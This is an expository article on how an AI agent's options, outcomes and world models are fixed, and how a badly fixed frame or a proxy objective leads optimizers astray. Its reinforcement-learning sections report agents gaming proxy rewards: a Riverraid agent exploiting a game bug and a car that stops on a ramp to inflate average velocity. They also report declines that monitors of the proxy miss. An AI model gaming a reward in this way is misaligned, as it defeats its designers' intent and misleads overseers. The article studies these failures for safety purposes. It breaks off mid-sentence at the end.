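# How an AI agent's options and world models get fixed, and what goes wrong when they are fixed badly

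## What has to be settled before an agent can optimize

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, firm or machine) chooses, or should choose, among actions when it does not know everything about its situation. The standard recommendation is to optimize, which means estimating how good the results of each action are likely to be and taking the action that scores best. Much of artificial intelligence uses the same idea. For example, a chess program and a robot planning a route both compare actions by their expected results.

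An optimizer can compare only the possibilities it represents, so three things must be fixed before it starts: the actions it can choose among (its action set), the differences between results that its model or objective can register (its outcome categories), and the descriptions of the world to which it can assign any probability (its hypothesis space). Together these make up the agent's frame. This use of "frame" differs from two others in AI, the "frame problem", which concerns how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged, and "Cartesian frames", a mathematical account of the boundary between an agent and its environment. A designer may write the frame down, a user may narrow it in a prompt, training may instil it, the surroundings may alter it, and the agent may build part of it through its own search. When the frame is bad, correct optimization within it yields a bad choice,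 and no step of the calculation reveals the fault.

### The decision table

The usual vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972). The world is whatever a person is concerned with, and a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. An outcome, which Savage calls a "consequence", is anything that may happen to the person. An action is a function that assigns one outcome to each state. Probabilities measure how likely the agent thinks each state is, and utilities measure how much the agent values each outcome. The expected utility of an action a is the sum over all states s of P(s) × U(a(s)), and the optimizer chooses the action with the largest expected utility.

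Savage's own example is an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage doesn't assign numbers to the outcomes, but simple ones help show the mechanism. Suppose an omelette is worth its number of eggs, washing a saucer subtracts 0.3, and a bad egg in the bowl leaves 0.

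| Action | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg bad | Expected utility, 10% chance of a bad egg | Expected utility, 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 6 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.94 |
| Break into saucer | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 5.69 |
| Throw away | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the probability of a bad egg is 10%, the saucer is the best action, with an expected value of 0.9 × 5.7 + 0.1 × 4.7 = 5.6. If the probability is p, the bowl has an expected value of 6 − 6p and the saucer 5.7 − p, and the saucer is best whenever p is between 6% and 70%.

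If the saucer is removed from the list and the chance of a bad egg is 10%, the optimizer compares 5.4 with 5 and breaks the egg into the bowl, risking all the eggs. Its probabilities, utilities and arithmetic are all correct, but the missing action causes an expected loss of 0.2 of an egg. That loss is largest, at about half an egg, when the chance of a bad egg is one in six.

Leaving a consequence out of the outcomes causes a different problem. At a 1% chance of a bad egg, the bowl is the right choice, with a value of 5.94 against 5.69 for the saucer. If the outcomes omit washing the saucer, its value rises to 5.99 and the cook chooses it instead. The same switch happens at any other chance of a bad egg below 6%, because inspecting the egg now appears to have no downside. The cook then washes a saucer even when the egg is almost certainly good.

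Savage foresaw objections that such a table is incomplete, and he answers each by enlarging it. If a cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, the table needs four states instead of two. If the cook would also have to decide what to eat after spoiling the omelette, the single action "break into bowl" should become several, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". A complete plan for later contingencies therefore counts as one action.

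### Small worlds and grand worlds

This kind of enlargement has no natural end. At its limit, a person would have to choose now, once and for all, a policy for their whole life in its smallest details. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous" and adds that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Instead, they select a small world from the grand world, which contains everything that could matter to them, and optimize within the small world. The theory of rational choice applies only after that selection and has no rule for making it. Savage writes that he is "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and that the selection may be "a matter of judgment and experience".

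One way to shrink a world is to neglect distinctions between its states. If only the brown egg in a dozen matters, the small-world state "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 states of the full dozen, one for each possible condition of the other eleven. The other way is to drop states, which Savage allows when the person regards them as virtually impossible. Neglecting distinctions does no harm as long as the utility of each coarse outcome equals the probability-weighted average utility of the finer outcomes inside it, and that average is the same whichever action leads there. The omelette problem fails the second condition if its outcomes leave out washing the saucer, because "six-egg omelette" is then worth 6 when the egg is broken into the bowl and 5.7 when it is broken into the saucer.

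Savage also found a subtler trouble. Someone called Jones is choosing between a sedan and a convertible, and owning the convertible looks like a definite outcome. Yet its worth depends on whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, falls ill or lives through an inflation. What the small world treats as a sure outcome is, in the grand world, an action with uncertain results. It follows that a person can satisfy every one of Savage's consistency axioms within the small world while the probabilities that fit those choices are wrong. The fitted probability of an event B is

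Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the person's probability in the grand world, h and g are a better and a worse prize, and E is the expected value. Suppose that a warm holiday has probability ½, and that winning the convertible is worth 3 units more than winning nothing if the holiday happens and 1 unit more if it does not. Then Q(holiday) = 1.5/2 = ¾. Bets with the car as the prize would suggest 75% confidence in a holiday to which Jones gives 50%. The two agree when the value of the prize does not vary with the event, as with the numbers drawn in an ordinary lottery. Savage thought the danger of being misled remote but could find no workable test for it, because checking the condition requires knowledge of the grand world. Consistency inside a frame is therefore no guarantee that the frame is a good one.

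Scholars disagree about how much to make of this. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads Savage as forbidding any use of the theory outside small worlds, and cites the words "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" as evidence. In Savage's text, those words describe carrying the proverb "look before you leap" to extremes, and Savage goes on to keep the proverb, in moderation, as the proper subject of the theory. Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, accuses Savage of assuming that a fuller analysis can never change the choice, and offers hiring a car as a counterexample. If there is a 40% chance that the department pays, and an Alfa Romeo is worth 10 if it does and −1 if it does not, the Alfa Romeo has an expected value of 3.4, against 2 for an economy car. Including the chairman's displeasure lowers the two outcomes to 8 and −4 and the expected value to 0.8, so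 the economy car becomes the better choice. Loui's remedy is to treat every analysis as a provisional argument that a larger one may defeat. That is sensible practice, but it leaves open when to stop enlarging the analysis, and Loui accepts that at some level one has to take one's chances.

The problem also arises outside expected utility theory. Defenders of Conviction Narrative Theory, which explains choices by the stories people form about their situation, criticize probabilistic theories for failing in grand worlds. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, replies that this is a double standard because their own theory has the same problem.

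### States that belong to the decision maker

Savage takes the states as given once the small world is in place. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) do not assume any states, because a choice such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" only describes something one could do. They instead take the objects of choice to be short programs. Buying the shares is a program, and so is "if t then a else b", where a and b are programs and t is a test (a yes-or-no question about the world). They prove that if a person's preferences among such programs meet certain consistency conditions, there is a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability and a utility function under which the person prefers one program to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. States and outcomes therefore belong to the decision maker, as probabilities and utilities do, and not to the problem.

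Blume and colleagues' main example is a medical experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 surgery patients, 90 live through the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years. Others read that 10 die in that period and 66 are dead after five years. The facts are identical, but 18% preferred radiation under the first wording and 44% under the second. These preferences are inconsistent if a single table represents the choice for both groups. They need not be inconsistent in Blume and colleagues' view, because a person may not connect the test "90 live" with the test "10 die". Such a person may be maximizing expected utility over states in which one is true and the other is false.

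The proposal moves the prior choice to the language of tests and the list of primitive choices, which are still given as part of the problem. No plan can depend on a question that the language cannot express. A person's choices also do not single out one set of states. Two investors can have exactly the same preferences over the basic trades even if one asks whether Google is a good investment and the other lacks the concept. An observer who sees only their trades therefore cannot tell which distinctions either of them draws.

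### Choosing repeatedly

For an agent that acts many times in succession, researchers in planning and in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) commonly use a Markov decision process, or MDP. It is a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, here meaning momentary situations.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
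- R(s, a) is the reward, a number for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

A policy π gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action. The agent seeks the policy that maximizes the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + ⋯. "Crack the egg into the saucer, tip it into the bowl if it is good, discard it if it is bad" is a policy here but a single action in Savage's table.

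"Markov" refers to the strong assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include whatever matters about the past. If the state records how many eggs are in the bowl but not the age of the carton, the policy has to treat fresh and stale eggs alike.

In classical planning, a designer typically writes the whole tuple by hand. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually fixes S, A, R and γ, while a simulator or the physical environment supplies T, which the agent learns about by trial. *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims* (Dennis, 2023) describes writing such a specification as an act of communication in which a designer reduces a vague real-world problem to an explicit computational one. The utility lost by specifying the wrong problem divides into the loss from omitting helpful information and the loss from stating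 incorrect information. Omissions are harder to find by proofreading because there is no wrong entry to correct.

### Learning inside a hypothesis space

An agent that does not know how its surroundings respond can hold several world models at once and shift its confidence among them. Bayes' rule says how. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in the space. Suppose the cook considers two kinds of supplier, one with 1% bad eggs and one with 10%, and thinks them equally likely. The chance that the next egg is bad is then 5.5%, just under the 6% at which the saucer starts to pay, so the cook uses the bowl. One bad egg raises the probability of the worse supplier to 10/11. The chance for the next egg becomes about 9.2%, and the cook rightly changes to the saucer.

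Suppose instead that 80% of this supplier's eggs are bad. As evidence accumulates, the cook becomes practically certain of the 10% hypothesis, the closer of the two to the truth. The cook therefore keeps using the saucer indefinitely, even though it is better to throw the eggs away unopened when more than 70% are bad. More eggs cannot correct this, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis with prior probability zero always keeps probability zero. The cook's hypotheses violate realizability, the assumption that the truth is one of the hypotheses in the space. This is an example of misspecification, a mismatch between the possibilities a model includes and what is true.

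The standard guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on realizability, meaning that the true state is among those the learner considers possible. In *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung 2026), a Bayesian who receives infinitely many signals learns the true state perfectly if it is among the states considered, each of those states has positive prior probability, and no two of them generate signals in the same way. Leung then limits the learner to a fixed number of memory states. When there are many possible states relative to that memory, it can be optimal to ignore some entirely and concentrate on the rest. A narrow hypothesis space can therefore be reasonable, at least for a learner that has weighed what it leaves out.

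Bayes' rule redistributes probability within a given space of possibilities, but it provides no method for changing the space when new information requires a different one. Binmore argues that in such cases, a person who could not examine every possibility in advance may have good reason to reverse an earlier judgement about which of two events is more likely. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2025) studies agents whose decision trees grow in ways they cannot accurately model beforehand.

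### Agents that act through tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer embeds it in a program that offers tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line, each with a name and a description. The model receives these descriptions along with the user's request and writes a tool call, which is an instruction to use one of the tools. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model writes a final answer or the program stops.

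Usually nobody writes down a set of states or a transition function for such an agent. Its world model is implicit in what it learned during training and in the text in its context. Its action set needs particular care because the term can mean three different lists. The declared actions are those that designers or users say the agent may take. The reachable actions are those it can carry out in its surroundings. The considered actions are those it generates and compares when it decides. A developer may declare a command line for running tests, but the same command line may also delete files or contact other machines if the account's permissions allow it. A declared tool is unreachable if its password has expired, and a saucer at the back of the cupboard is reachable, but the cook won't use it if it never comes to mind. The task's scope, meaning the systems and actions that its instructions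 permit, may be narrower than the tool list and is often vaguer.

Each part of the decision problem can come from several places at once.

| Part | Who or what may supply it |
|---|---|
| Actions | The designer's tool list or motor commands; the limits in a user's prompt; habits from training; the permissions and equipment in the surroundings; the options the agent's own search turns up |
| States and world models | The designer's variables or simulator; facts stated in the prompt; training; what the surroundings let the agent observe; models the agent builds for itself |
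| Outcome categories | The designer's sensors and measurements; results the prompt mentions; distinctions learned in training or drawn by the agent |
| Probabilities | The designer's prior; claims in the prompt; training data; the agent's own updating on what it observes |
| Utilities or rewards | The designer's reward function; the goal in the prompt; training on human judgements; the agent's inference about what people want |

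With such a mixture, the frame can easily change without anyone deciding to change it. When an administrator widens an account's permissions, every agent that uses the account can reach more actions, but the declared list stays the same.

### Errors in the frame and errors in the objective

An objective is wrong when the agent has adequate actions, outcomes and hypotheses but puts the wrong values on the outcomes. Suppose the cook subtracts 3 for washing instead of 0.3. At a 10% chance of a bad egg, the expected utility of using the saucer falls to 2.9, so the cook uses the bowl, just as when the saucer was missing. Correcting the number fixes this mistake, but when the saucer is missing, somebody must add the action, and no adjustment of the utilities can replace that.

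This suggests telling the two apart by holding the actions, states and outcomes fixed and asking whether new utilities alone could produce the right choices. They could not for the table without washing, so the error there is in the frame. The table's only outcomes are a six-egg omelette, a five-egg omelette and no omelette. Saucer and bowl differ only when the egg is bad, in which case the saucer yields a five-egg omelette and the bowl yields none. As long as five eggs are better than none, the saucer wins whenever the egg has any chance of being bad, even at the 1% chance where it should lose.

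The distinction is less clear when the table lists "a saucer to wash" as a separate result but gives washing a utility of zero. The expected values and the choice are then the same as in the table that omits washing, but changing the utilities is now enough to fix the error. Similarly, a designer may delete a forbidden action from the action set or give it a prohibitive penalty, and the agent avoids it either way. Designers can also use the objective to make up for an outcome the model omits. Subtracting 0.3 utility for every use of the saucer restores the right choice, even if the table doesn't list washing. This works because the penalty depends only on the action. If washing lowered utility by 0.3 on most days but by 3 when the hot water was off, and the model had no variable for hot water, any single penalty would be wrong on one kind of day or the other.

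## Planning: the missing bridge and the side effects a planner cannot see

In planning, a program works out a sequence of actions before carrying any of them out. To do this, it needs an action model, which describes when each action is possible and what it changes. This model contains most of the agent's frame. A river-crossing puzzle that AI researchers have studied since the 1960s shows how many decisions go into writing an action model.

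Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river with a rowing boat that seats two. The cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank. How can all six cross?

The standard encoding uses three digits for the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the start is 331 and the goal is 000. There are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 such triples, of which 20 are safe. If the starting bank has no missionaries or all three, any number of cannibals is safe, which makes eight combinations. If it has one or two missionaries, the other bank has missionaries too, and both banks are safe only if each has as many missionaries as cannibals. That adds two combinations. The boat can be on either side in all ten, which gives the 20 safe triples.

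An action sends one or two people across in the boat. The shortest solutions take 11 crossings, and this is one of them:

| Crossing | In the boat | Triple afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One missionary and one cannibal go over | 220 |
| 2 | One missionary comes back | 321 |
| 3 | Two cannibals go over | 300 |
| 4 | One cannibal comes back | 311 |
| 5 | Two missionaries go over | 110 |
| 6 | One missionary and one cannibal come back | 221 |
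| 7 | Two missionaries go over | 020 |
| 8 | One cannibal comes back | 031 |
| 9 | Two cannibals go over | 010 |
| 10 | One cannibal comes back | 021 |
| 11 | Two cannibals go over | 000 |

### Better encodings of the same puzzle

In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), Amarel arrived at the triples through a series of reformulations, each making the puzzle easier to solve. If every person is named, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to place six people and a boat on two banks. The rules depend only on numbers, so counting people instead of naming them cuts this to 32. Amarel's first formal version also treated loading, rowing and unloading as separate actions. He then proved that if both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the missionaries in the boat are safe too, whatever the boat's size. The program can therefore treat the three steps as one action and skip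 the situations in between.

Symmetry reduces the search further. Subtracting a triple from 331 gives its mirror image, and any legal sequence of crossings is also legal when run backwards through the mirror images. A program can therefore search five crossings forward from the start, use their mirror images as the last five, and look for one crossing that joins the halves. Five crossings lead to 110, whose mirror image, 221, is one crossing away. Finally, Amarel plotted missionaries against cannibals on a grid, where the safe points form a Z. A few large moves along the Z, each made up of a routine series of crossings, solve the puzzle with almost no search, however many people there are. The grid also shows why five missionaries and five cannibals can never cross in a boat for two.

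These changes are harmless because what can happen next, and how good it is, don't depend on which missionary is in the boat. Savage gave the same reason for neglecting some distinctions. If only one of the cannibals could row, the counts would omit where that cannibal is, and some of the plans they allow would be impossible.

Amarel also noticed that people get stuck at the sixth crossing, which takes a missionary and a cannibal back to the starting bank. They tend not to consider it because it looks like a step in the wrong direction, even though it is one of the declared actions and the only alternative is to undo the fifth crossing. A program that tries every legal crossing doesn't get stuck there.

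### The bridge upstream

In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy (1980) asked what justifies the step from the English puzzle to the triples. He imagined a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If the person posing the puzzle excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When told the official solution, the solver objects that the boat may leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster may swallow it.

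If there were a bridge, crossing it would be an available action that the triples cannot express. Searching all 32 of them would never find it, just as no calculation can restore the saucer to the omelette table. McCarthy considered it cheating to fix this by adding a sentence saying that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it. People solve the puzzle without one, and a complete version might amount to giving the program Amarel's encoding in English. He wanted a general form of reasoning that would lead a program from the puzzle and common sense to the encoding.

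McCarthy proposed circumscription. A program that circumscribes a category conjectures that it contains only the things whose existence follows from the facts at hand. The facts of the puzzle imply a boat but not a bridge or helicopter, so the program concludes that there is neither. The same reasoning, applied to every category of object, would also rule out oars, which the puzzle doesn't mention either. McCarthy avoids this by writing the common-sense knowledge as "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it" and circumscribing the things that could prevent it, such as a leak or a lack of oars. Nothing in the facts implies any of these, so the program concludes that the boat works. The drawback is that the program's language must treat "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of object.

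Circumscription is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. The sentence "there is a bridge a mile upstream, and the boat has a leak" contradicts nothing in the puzzle, but a program given that sentence can no longer conclude that the triples are adequate. McCarthy thought that puzzle solvers may take the circumscribed reading for granted, whereas someone who met these six people at a real river should treat it as a hypothesis. Circumscription therefore gives a program a principled way to close its action set and to reopen it when a new fact arrives. The fact has to come from elsewhere, and a planner without information about the bridge will conclude that there is none.

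Some researchers suggested giving the bridge a low probability instead. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal reading before they think of bridges or sea monsters, and usually never list these among the possibilities or give them a probability. Bayes' rule therefore can't help, because it only updates probabilities that have already been assigned.

Deployed systems can lack a bridge too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a driving system that avoided running into birds, as its users wanted, but lacked the knowledge that it could edge forward to startle them and then drive on. Its objective was sound but its action set was too small, and its developers later added the missing knowledge.

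### What an action leaves unchanged, and what can stop it

McCarthy's puzzle illustrates two problems in writing an action model. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. To work out that 331 becomes 220, a program needs the facts that the four people who stayed behind are still there and that the boat still seats two, but the puzzle's text includes neither. A model with 10 actions and 100 facts might need close to 1,000 statements of the form "this action does not affect that fact". The qualification problem is the difficulty of stating everything that could stop an action from working, because the list of possible obstacles, such as a leak, missing oars or a sea monster, has no natural end.

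The triples meet both demands by leaving things out. The notation has no way to represent a failed crossing or a change to anything but its three numbers. Planning languages commonly make a similar assumption, that an action changes only what its description lists. This saves the author of the model from writing the 1,000 statements, and it is correct in the puzzle. Outside puzzles, if the author forgets an effect, the planner assumes it doesn't happen.

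Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe a robot that must push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything it needs to find the fastest route, but not the box's effect on a rug. The fastest route crosses the rug and dirties it. They call such undesired, unmodelled results negative side effects. They attribute incomplete models partly to the qualification problem and partly to the ramification problem, which is the difficulty of listing an action's indirect effects.

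A program that learns its action model from data can make the same omission. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) therefore defines a side effect as a change in the real world, whether or not the model predicts it. If the definition counted only the changes the model predicts, a planner with a poor model could appear to have no side effects.

### Asking before changing things

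A planner may predict a side effect without knowing whether anyone minds it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study a robot that has to turn off a switch across a room. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the others involve opening a door or moving boxes that may contain something fragile. The robot has a complete Markov decision process for the room. It sorts the room's features into free ones, which it may change, locked ones, which it must not change, and unknown ones, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise. It then finds the best policy that changes only free features.

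That policy may be very slow, so the robot can ask the user about a limited number of features. It first discards questions about irrelevant features; a feature is relevant only if the best policy would change it under some possible set of permissions. In the example, the robot never asks about one box and one door because they are in nobody's way. From the relevant features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking something else.

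Suppose the known safe route has a penalty of 10, a route over carpet A has a penalty of 4, a route over carpet B has a penalty of 6, and the robot can ask about only one carpet. If it asks about A, the worst case is that A is locked and B is free. The robot then takes the safe route, with a penalty of 10, when asking about B would have reduced the penalty to 6, so its regret is 4. If it asks about B, the worst case is that B is locked and A is free, and its regret is 10 − 4 = 6, so it should ask about A.

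Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets, in 1,500 trials. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and scaled much better as the number of features per question grew. A faster greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets or almost all the relevant ones. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that the robot starts out knowing a safe policy. The robot instead asks questions until it finds one or proves that none exists.

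This caution covers only the features the designer listed. If the designer gave a carpet no variable, the robot could not lock it or ask about it, and would cross it.

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) starts instead with an agent that knows nothing about its side effects when it is deployed. The agent collects feedback, from people or from its own exploration, and learns a penalty for side effects that it can apply to new situations. It then plans again, putting the assigned task first and avoiding side effects second. It considers every policy whose expected reward is at least V* − δ, where V* is the best expected reward for the task and δ is the allowed loss, called the slack. From these it picks the policy with the lowest expected penalty. If pushing the box over the rug takes 10 minutes and going round it takes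 12, the agent goes round only if the slack is at least 2 minutes.

The method reduced side effects in the paper's experiments, but different kinds of feedback introduced different biases into what the agent learned. The method also needs a state description detailed enough to tell harmful situations from harmless ones. If the robot's model records where the box is but not where the rug is, the robot can learn to avoid parts of the floor. When somebody moves the rug, the robot will keep avoiding the old place and dirty the rug in the new one.

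For agents whose models may be too poor for this, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose changing the surroundings. The agent shows a person sample routes, the person makes a small change to the room, such as moving the rug, and the agent plans again. The agent needs no new outcome categories, because the person supplies the missing distinction. Both approaches are for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, since the agent or the person may learn of the damage only after it has happened.

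### Optimizing only some of what people value

An objective can omit a distinction even when the action model is accurate. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove what happens in this case under certain assumptions. The state of the world, s, is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that a person values. The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The agent receives a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others, and it increases this proxy as far as possible.

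If this process settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. If the world starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, an agent that maximizes happiness alone moves it to about (4.25, 0), where utility is about 4.25.

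Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns how bad such an outcome can get. Its condition is that, for every utility level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. This condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every proxy of this kind and every attribute it ignores, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that optimization brings true utility down to u or below. Lowering the floor for beauty in Neth's example shows the effect:

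| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

The theorem describes the limit of optimization, but early optimization can still increase true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a content recommender in which people value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy counts only the first two, true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Optimizing for any other pair also ends in a loss of true utility.

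Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It doesn't guarantee harm when floors are high. For example, if the world starts at (2, 2), the same happiness-maximizing agent raises utility from 4 to 4.25. Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although the same kind of failure occurs with those. Neth's replacement, called Actual Balance, requires that some ignored attribute starts above its floor and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. This condition correctly holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). It assumes much of what it is meant to explain, but a designer can use it to ask whether the world would be worse than it is now if this attribute fell as low as it can go.

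Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider holding the ignored attributes constant, much as Zhang and colleagues' robot locks unknown features. With beauty fixed at 3, the agent can raise happiness only to about 3.58, and utility rises from 6 to 6.58, close to the best possible. They also consider having a person keep changing which attributes the proxy counts. Combining the two remedies leads to the best state, given some further assumptions about the shapes of U and C. Neth objects that this requires measuring attributes that people left out of the proxy because they were hard to measure. Neth more modestly suggests that the agent stop optimizing when things appear to be getting worse, which requires only a rough sense of whether true utility is rising or falling.

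A proxy can include every attribute people value and still fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. The paper proves that, when the possible states are bounded, optimizing some proxy of this kind will push true utility to a level η or below if and only if some efficient state has true utility of η or less. In Neth's example, the proxy 20x + y includes beauty, but optimizing it still drives beauty to zero. The paper's own example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Here the outcome categories are adequate and the error is in the objective, so new weights would correct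 it. The theorem establishes that such proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

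## Reinforcement learning: a traffic controller given finer actions

The theorems about proxies describe agents that optimize without limit. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured what happens as learning agents get better at optimizing. They trained agents of varying capability on flawed proxy rewards and scored them by the true reward. In one experiment, they changed only how precisely the agent could control a car's acceleration.

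They used four simulators and nine proxies, including these:

| Simulator | What the agent controls | True reward | One of the proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Acceleration of self-driving cars among human-like drivers | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Average velocity replaces commute time |
| COVID response | Whether to tighten, relax or keep distancing rules each day | Low health, economic and political costs | Political cost left out |
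| Riverraid, an Atari game | A plane's movement and shooting | Points and smooth flight | Too little weight on smooth flight |
| Blood glucose | A diabetic patient's insulin dose every five minutes | Low expected cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost |

Most of the experiments varied the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the COVID simulator, improving the agent's observations through more infection testing left the proxy reward about the same and slightly lowered the true reward.

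Some Riverraid agents also found a bug that let them hold the plane still at the start of a level while the game kept running, though nobody had declared this as an action. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes such failures, which require repairs to the environment, from flawed rewards. It acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and environments specify a task together.

### The car that never merged

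In one traffic scenario, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a highway, and the proxy is the average velocity of all cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

A car on the ramp can raise the proxy reward, average speed, by stopping. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges and everyone drives at 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it stops and the others drive at 30, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, but the stopped car's passenger never arrives. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out that the stopped car also blocks those behind it, so the average commute time grows without limit.

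Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, meaning a capability threshold at which the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. They found phase transitions with four of the nine proxies. A trend measured on smaller networks would not have predicted the drop. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. For the velocity proxy, their three detectors scored between 53% and 71% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

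### Rounding the accelerations

To test the effect of precision, Pan and colleagues fixed the network size and rounded each acceleration the agent chose to the nearest multiple of a step size ε. If ε is 1, an output of −0.4 becomes 0 and the car keeps its speed. If ε is 0.25, the same output becomes −0.5 and the car brakes. As the steps became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant but the true reward fell.

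Pan and colleagues do not describe how the driving changed in these runs. The stopped car and the phase transitions come from the runs that varied network size, so they don't show that finer steps have the same effects, and a car can stop even with coarse steps.

The two rewards do support a more limited explanation. Halving ε keeps every old acceleration and adds new ones in between, so the best attainable proxy reward cannot fall. The proxy reward hardly changed, so the agent must have used its extra precision to drive in ways that scored about the same on the proxy but worse on the true reward. Anyone monitoring only the proxy would have missed this decline. The evidence is thin because it comes from one simulator and one network size.

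### Designers who remove actions

Pan and colleagues set the precision themselves, and designers make similar choices whenever they prepare a task for reinforcement learning. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) describes three common ways video-game researchers change the available actions: removing some, replacing a continuous control with a few fixed settings, and merging combinations of buttons into single actions. The winners of one Minecraft contest, for example, reduced the game's many keys and mouse movements to ten actions.

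Designers do this because an untrained agent explores more or less at random. If it can walk backwards as well as forwards, it wastes time jittering on the spot. Kanervisto and colleagues tested the practice in several games:

- In Obstacle Tower, a platform game, agents that could move backwards learned more slowly.
- In a StarCraft II task about building soldiers, removing unnecessary actions considerably improved final performance. In two simpler StarCraft tasks it made no difference.
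- In Doom, a shooting game, continuous mouse control prevented learning in all but the easiest scenario. In the harder scenarios, however, agents with more buttons did better.

Kanervisto and colleagues advise designers to start with only the necessary actions and add others once the agent can learn. The designer alone chooses the action set here, so if the designer removes a useful button, the agent cannot discover the loss. They trained and judged their agents by the same score, so their results cover how an action set affects learning but not what happens when the reward is wrong.

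### Supervisors who override actions

An agent may choose one action and carry out another, because a supervisor intervenes or a motor is damaged. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, represent this with a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds a function P_A to the ordinary Markov decision process. P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that an agent with policy π carries out action a in state s. Without interference, it equals π(a | s). Pan and colleagues' rounding is one kind of modification. Since P_A can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other states.

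Whether an agent adapts to such changes depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

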